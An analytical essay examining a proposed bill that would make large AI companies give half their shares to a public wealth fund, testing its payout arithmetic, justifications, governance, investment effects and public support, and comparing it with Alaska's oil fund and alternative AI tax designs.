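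The shares would go into a public wealth fund. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. But the bill only authorises this spending, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone received a payment.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party. The commissioners would also put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even if doing so reduced profit.

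### Checking the $7 trillion and the $1,000

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, provided Congress spends nothing on services. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

A fund that owned half of each company would need companies worth $14 trillion in total to reach $7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.4 trillion, and a half stake in them would pay each person only about $174 a year. Most of the fund's value would have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and the AI divisions of firms like Google.

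Finding cash for the payouts would be harder than getting the shares. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. At their autumn 2026 pace, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud division together make about $381 billion a year in operating profit, while OpenAI and Anthropic make losses. If NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud division paid all of this out, the fund's half would come to about $560 a person, before corporate tax and with nothing left for new data centres. Other taxed companies, such as Microsoft's cloud business, would add to this, but they seem unlikely to cover the gap without cutting investment.

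Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies' value fell. This is true only in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares. If the shares' value halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would fall to about $515.

Many Americans would also pay part of the tax through their savings. Suppose someone has $50,000 in an S&P 500 index fund, with a third of it in the seven big technology companies. If half of those companies' value comes from AI, the tax would cost this saver about $4,200, or roughly four years of payments. People without shares would lose nothing this way, and the richest households would lose the most.

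### Whether the design fits the reasons

In the bill's findings, Sanders gives two reasons for the tax. One is that AI is a "public resource" whose value comes from humanity's collective intelligence. The other is that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of hundreds of millions of people. Both can be true, since a novelist can own her book while nobody owns the language she wrote it in. But the first is a reason to pay the public as a whole, and the second to pay the people whose work was taken.

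If the companies stole from creators, they owe the creators. Under the bill, an American novelist whose book a company copied would get $1,030, the same as a neighbour who has never written anything. A Kenyan novelist whose book was also copied would get nothing. The bill doesn't change copyright law, so both novelists could still sue. A company that had paid to license every text it used would owe half of its shares, as would one that had taken every text from a pirate library.

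If AI draws on humanity's common inheritance, people everywhere have a claim to the wealth it produces, including a farmer in Bihar. Limiting the money to people in the United States makes more sense on Nagel's theory that economic justice applies only within a state. Rawls would also have let a society share its wealth among its own members, but he would have paid the worst-off first. The bill leaves Congress free to do that, though Sanders's example of $1,000 each would pay rich and poor the same amount.

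The common inheritance is a weak reason to take half the shares of a company that builds data centres and has never trained a model. The economic rent that suppliers collect is a better reason, but half the shares would include half the ordinary return on the company's buildings as well as half of any rent.

Harm to neighbours is another reason to tax data centres. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the Ohio utility AEP told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Those households have a claim against the data centres regardless of who wrote the training text. A charge on data centres' electricity, paid back to those households, would compensate them far more precisely than a national share fund.

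The findings contain no reason why the public should own exactly half. Paine proposed a tenth, and Simon thought 90% was justified. Half makes more sense as a way to get control than as a judgment about who deserves the money. With 50% of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, which is what Sanders says he wants it to do.

The bill does least for the builders' claim. It makes no allowance for effort, skill or risk, so it takes the same fraction from a founder as from someone who bought shares last week. An early backer whose $1 million stake had grown to $500 million would keep $250 million. Investors who put money into Anthropic in May 2026 had gained about 50% by November, so losing half their shares would leave them with about 75 cents for each dollar they invested.

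### Control and new investment

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government that owns part of an AI company can't regulate it neutrally. He points out that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason never to let them fail. The bill bans the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and might want to if millions of voters relied on the payments.

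The president could dismiss the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, which would give them some independence. That protection may not last, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court.

The commission's power could also work against its own purposes. If a company could earn an extra $10 billion a year by replacing its customer-service staff with AI, the fund's half would be worth about $15 a year to each American, but its directors would probably have to vote no for the sake of the workers. And if the commission thought OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving too fast to be safe, it might not be able to slow them down together. The bill forbids it from using its votes in a way that coordinates rival companies' competitive conduct, and a joint delay looks very much like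 such coordination.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see the appeal of a surprise tax on existing wealth, because it can't change what people have already built. But they think it is impractical, partly because investors would fear expropriation.

Under the Sanders bill, investors would pay more than once, because whenever a taxed company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the Treasury the same number for free. If private investors put another $100 million into a company and the project it pays for adds $150 million to the company's value, the Treasury, which still owns half, gains $75 million. The private owners as a group have paid $100 million for the other $75 million. To get $110 million back, they would need the project to add $220 million.

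Companies could avoid this by borrowing. If the company borrowed $100 million and repaid $110 million, the remaining $40 million would be split equally between the Treasury and the private owners, and the project would go ahead. But a young company with no profits can rarely borrow that much. Sanders could fix the problem by having the Treasury pay for its half of any new shares, as Norway in effect does when it refunds oil companies' losses. That would cost money and expose taxpayers to real risk.

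The $200 million threshold also creates a cliff. A start-up worth $4 billion with receipts of $199 million owes nothing, but with $201 million it owes shares worth $2 billion. Its founders would have a strong reason to delay sales to stay under the threshold. A tax that took a few per cent of the shares at $200 million and more as the company grew would avoid this.

Paying in shares only postpones the problem of valuing the companies. The bill caps annual spending at 5% of the fund's market value, so the Treasury would have to value companies that don't trade on a stock exchange, using the latest sale of shares, an appraisal or another reasonable method. In a boom, a single funding round at a high valuation could raise the amount Congress was allowed to spend without bringing the fund any cash.

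### What Alaska did with its oil

Sanders's main precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has invested part of the state's oil money since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200.

Alaska shows that an American government can hold a large fund for fifty years and give everyone a share, regardless of need or merit. The fund holds about $123,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, but the dividend is only about 1% of that, because the fund also helps pay for the state government. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American. If Congress paid out 1% of it, each person would get about $200.

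Alaska's dividend also depends on politics. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Congress would be just as free to spend the money for a national AI dividend on something else.

The biggest difference is how each government gets its share. As DeHaven notes, Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources that the state already owned or controlled. Alaska typically charges oil companies a royalty of an eighth of what they produce on its land, and puts at least a quarter of its royalties into the fund. It didn't take a half share in the oil companies. An eighth of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would be about $8.5 billion a year, while five per cent of a half share in the company would be about $37.5 billion.

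Supporters of the bill can reply that the public owns the training text much as Alaska owns its oil, but whether the public owns the text is the point in dispute. Alaska had legal title to the land before any company drilled, while many of the texts belong to particular people and nobody has legal title to the rest.

AI research can also leave the United States, while Alaska's oil deposits can't move. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its shareholders stayed mostly the same, or if its managers and a good part of its business stayed in the United States. Alaska's fund holds many kinds of investments, so it can survive the decline of oil. The Sanders fund would start out entirely in AI, so its payments would shrink if AI companies did badly.

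### Taxes on computing, tokens and data

Other proposals take less from the companies, or take it in a different form.

| Proposal | What it taxes or uses | Rate or amount | Who receives the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | No agreed rate | The government, perhaps for a basic income | Discourages building them |
| Token tax | AI services sold to the public | A percentage of the price | The government | Users probably pay much of it |
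| Levy on AI trained on public information | Commercial AI systems | No agreed rate | Creators, public media, libraries, open platforms, public AI | Someone must choose the institutions |
| Data-use tax | Amount of training data | Rises with the amount used | The government | Ignores what the company earns |
| Higher capital taxes | Company profits and gains on shares | A global minimum of 15%, more for the most profitable | Governments | Misses companies that make no profit yet |
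| Basic income | Any tax revenue | $12,000 a year each, for example | Everyone | About $4.1 trillion a year in the United States |
| Individual capital accounts | Shares or other assets | About $20,600 each from a $7 trillion fund | Everyone, as owners | People may sell early |

Korinek and Lockwood oppose compute taxes for now. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They prefer a sales tax on AI services that people buy for themselves, with businesses exempt so that the tax doesn't build up at every stage of production. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the paper.

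Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favour taxing tokens at the point of sale, partly because governments could enforce the tax with existing methods for tracking compute. The tax would have to be a percentage of the price, because a fixed fee of $1 per million tokens would have been 5% of the price of a GPT-3.5-level system in November 2022 and fourteen times the price by October 2024.

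Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, warn that a tax on American providers would send business customers to foreign ones. A tax only on sales to individuals in the United States would also cover foreign sellers, at least those large enough to find. But it would raise little, because AI companies sell mostly to businesses. A 10% tax on all of Anthropic's subscriptions would raise about $0.9 billion a year, or less than $3 per American, even if every subscriber were American.

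That is one reason Korinek and Lockwood want taxes on consumption in general. They prove that a steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% sales tax, $1,000 of savings buys $800 of goods, the same as if the government had taken 20% of the savings and charged no sales tax. So owners of AI fortunes pay the tax without having any shares seized, but only when they spend the money. Someone who lives modestly on a fortune and uses the rest to buy influence over politicians would pay very little tax for a long time.

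They would tax AI capital directly only if the economy changed so much that AI systems ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned. People would then have to decide how much of that capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow, as with a forest. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, so more patient people would take less. At 4%, if AI capital were worth $100 trillion, people would take $4 trillion that year.

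Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that people on both sides of this debate are far too confident about the coming decades. That is a good reason not to build a tax system now for Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, though they don't propose doing so.

*Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), written for the European group Open Future, proposes a levy to fund the people and institutions that maintain the common stock of knowledge. That use of the money fits the inheritance argument better than the Sanders bill does. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, Anthropic would have paid about $660 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times what Wikipedia's parent foundation spends in a year. But the retired cleaner, who inherits as much as anyone, would benefit only through better libraries and broadcasters.

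A data-use tax would depend more directly on how much of the inheritance a company uses, but it could charge the wrong companies. Faivre and Cen report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At the hypothetical rates used earlier for the tax that Spiekermann and colleagues propose, Meta would owe about $1.4 billion. Meta let people download Llama 3 for free, but it would owe as much as a company that trained on the same amount of text and kept its model secret. A company could also reduce its tax by training on text generated by other AI systems.

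### Taxing capital and paying people

Governments can tax capital in ordinary ways without a theory of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Roll Call. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the international minimum tax for the most profitable digital companies. Countries would find this hard to agree on, because in January 2026 those behind the minimum tax largely exempted American multinationals from it.

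A tax increase of ten percentage points on the profits of NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud division would raise about $38 billion a year, or $112 per American. Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion but would pay nothing until it made a profit. Its shareholders would pay capital gains tax only when they sold their shares, and under American law their heirs could avoid tax on gains made before the shareholder's death.

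These taxes could all pay for a basic income, but a large one would need far more money than AI companies now make. Paying everyone in America $1,000 a month would cost almost twelve times what Sanders's fund is supposed to spend. A fund that paid out 5% a year would have to be worth about $82 trillion to cover it.

Individual capital accounts would let people own AI shares themselves. Sanders's fund would belong to the state, and no citizen could sell or vote a share of it, so it is closer to Rawls's democratic socialism than to his property-owning democracy. With accounts, each person would hold about $20,600 of the same shares. They could sell them to start a business or pay off a debt, and no commission could withhold the money. But they could also sell everything in the first week. The ban on selling that Growiec and colleagues favour would prevent this, but it would also remove much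 of the freedom that makes ownership better than a benefit payment.

Korinek and Lockwood favor public funds and personal accounts as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares held in them pay little, but most people still have jobs. If AI replaces much of people's work, the shares become more valuable just as wages and wage taxes fall.

### What the public supports

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) about a senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half of them read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and half read no name. The proposal had the support of 69% of those who read no name and 64% of those who read Sanders's name, including 48% of the Republicans in that second group.

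This is strong support for an idea most people had probably only just heard of. But the question offered no neutral answer, and 48% of those who saw no name supported the plan only "somewhat". The question didn't mention the forced break-ups, the commission or the effect on people's retirement savings. It also didn't mention a yearly payment, which might have raised support.

Another Verasight poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), asked 1,000 adults earlier that month to tick any of seven policies they wanted. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, but only 39.9% ticked it, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3%. People who left a box empty may not oppose the policy, so the two polls don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that many people would accept a share of AI companies without making it their priority.

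CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested support for 79 economic policies after showing people short arguments on both sides. Most kept a majority, but policies on jobs and training did clearly better than those on taxes or ownership. CSAIP helps develop policies for sharing the gains from AI, so it had little reason to play down support for public ownership.

### Matching designs to claims

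Some designs can meet several claims at once. A government could make companies pay the authors they wronged, charge a levy for using what the public holds in common, and then tax the remaining profit to help the worst-off. The order matters because, if contributors and the public are owed something, their shares should be subtracted before the rest is taxed as the shareholders' own.

| Claim | What to take | How much | Who receives it | In what form |
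|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who built and financed AI | Rent that no one's contribution, effort or risk justifies | Only the part above a fair reward | Founders, staff and investors keep the rest; the public gets the rent | Pay and shares for the builders; a tax on rent for the public |
| Those whose work trained it | A fee for using their work | What the work added, or what a union could bargain for | Writers, artists, programmers and other contributors, in any country | Licence fees, royalties or damages |
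| Those with legitimate title | Only what a company took wrongly, or what the Lockean proviso requires | The victim's loss, with interest | The people the company wronged or left worse off | One-time compensation |
| Everyone, as heirs | A charge on what comes from the common inheritance | Disputed: Paine chose a tenth, Simon argued for 90% | Everyone in the world, including people not yet born | Equal payments from a permanent fund |
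| Whoever a fair agreement favours | Any income or wealth, from AI or elsewhere | As much as possible before the worst-off begin to lose | The worst-off, in one country for Rawls and worldwide for Beitz | Widely spread ownership, with income support for those who need it |
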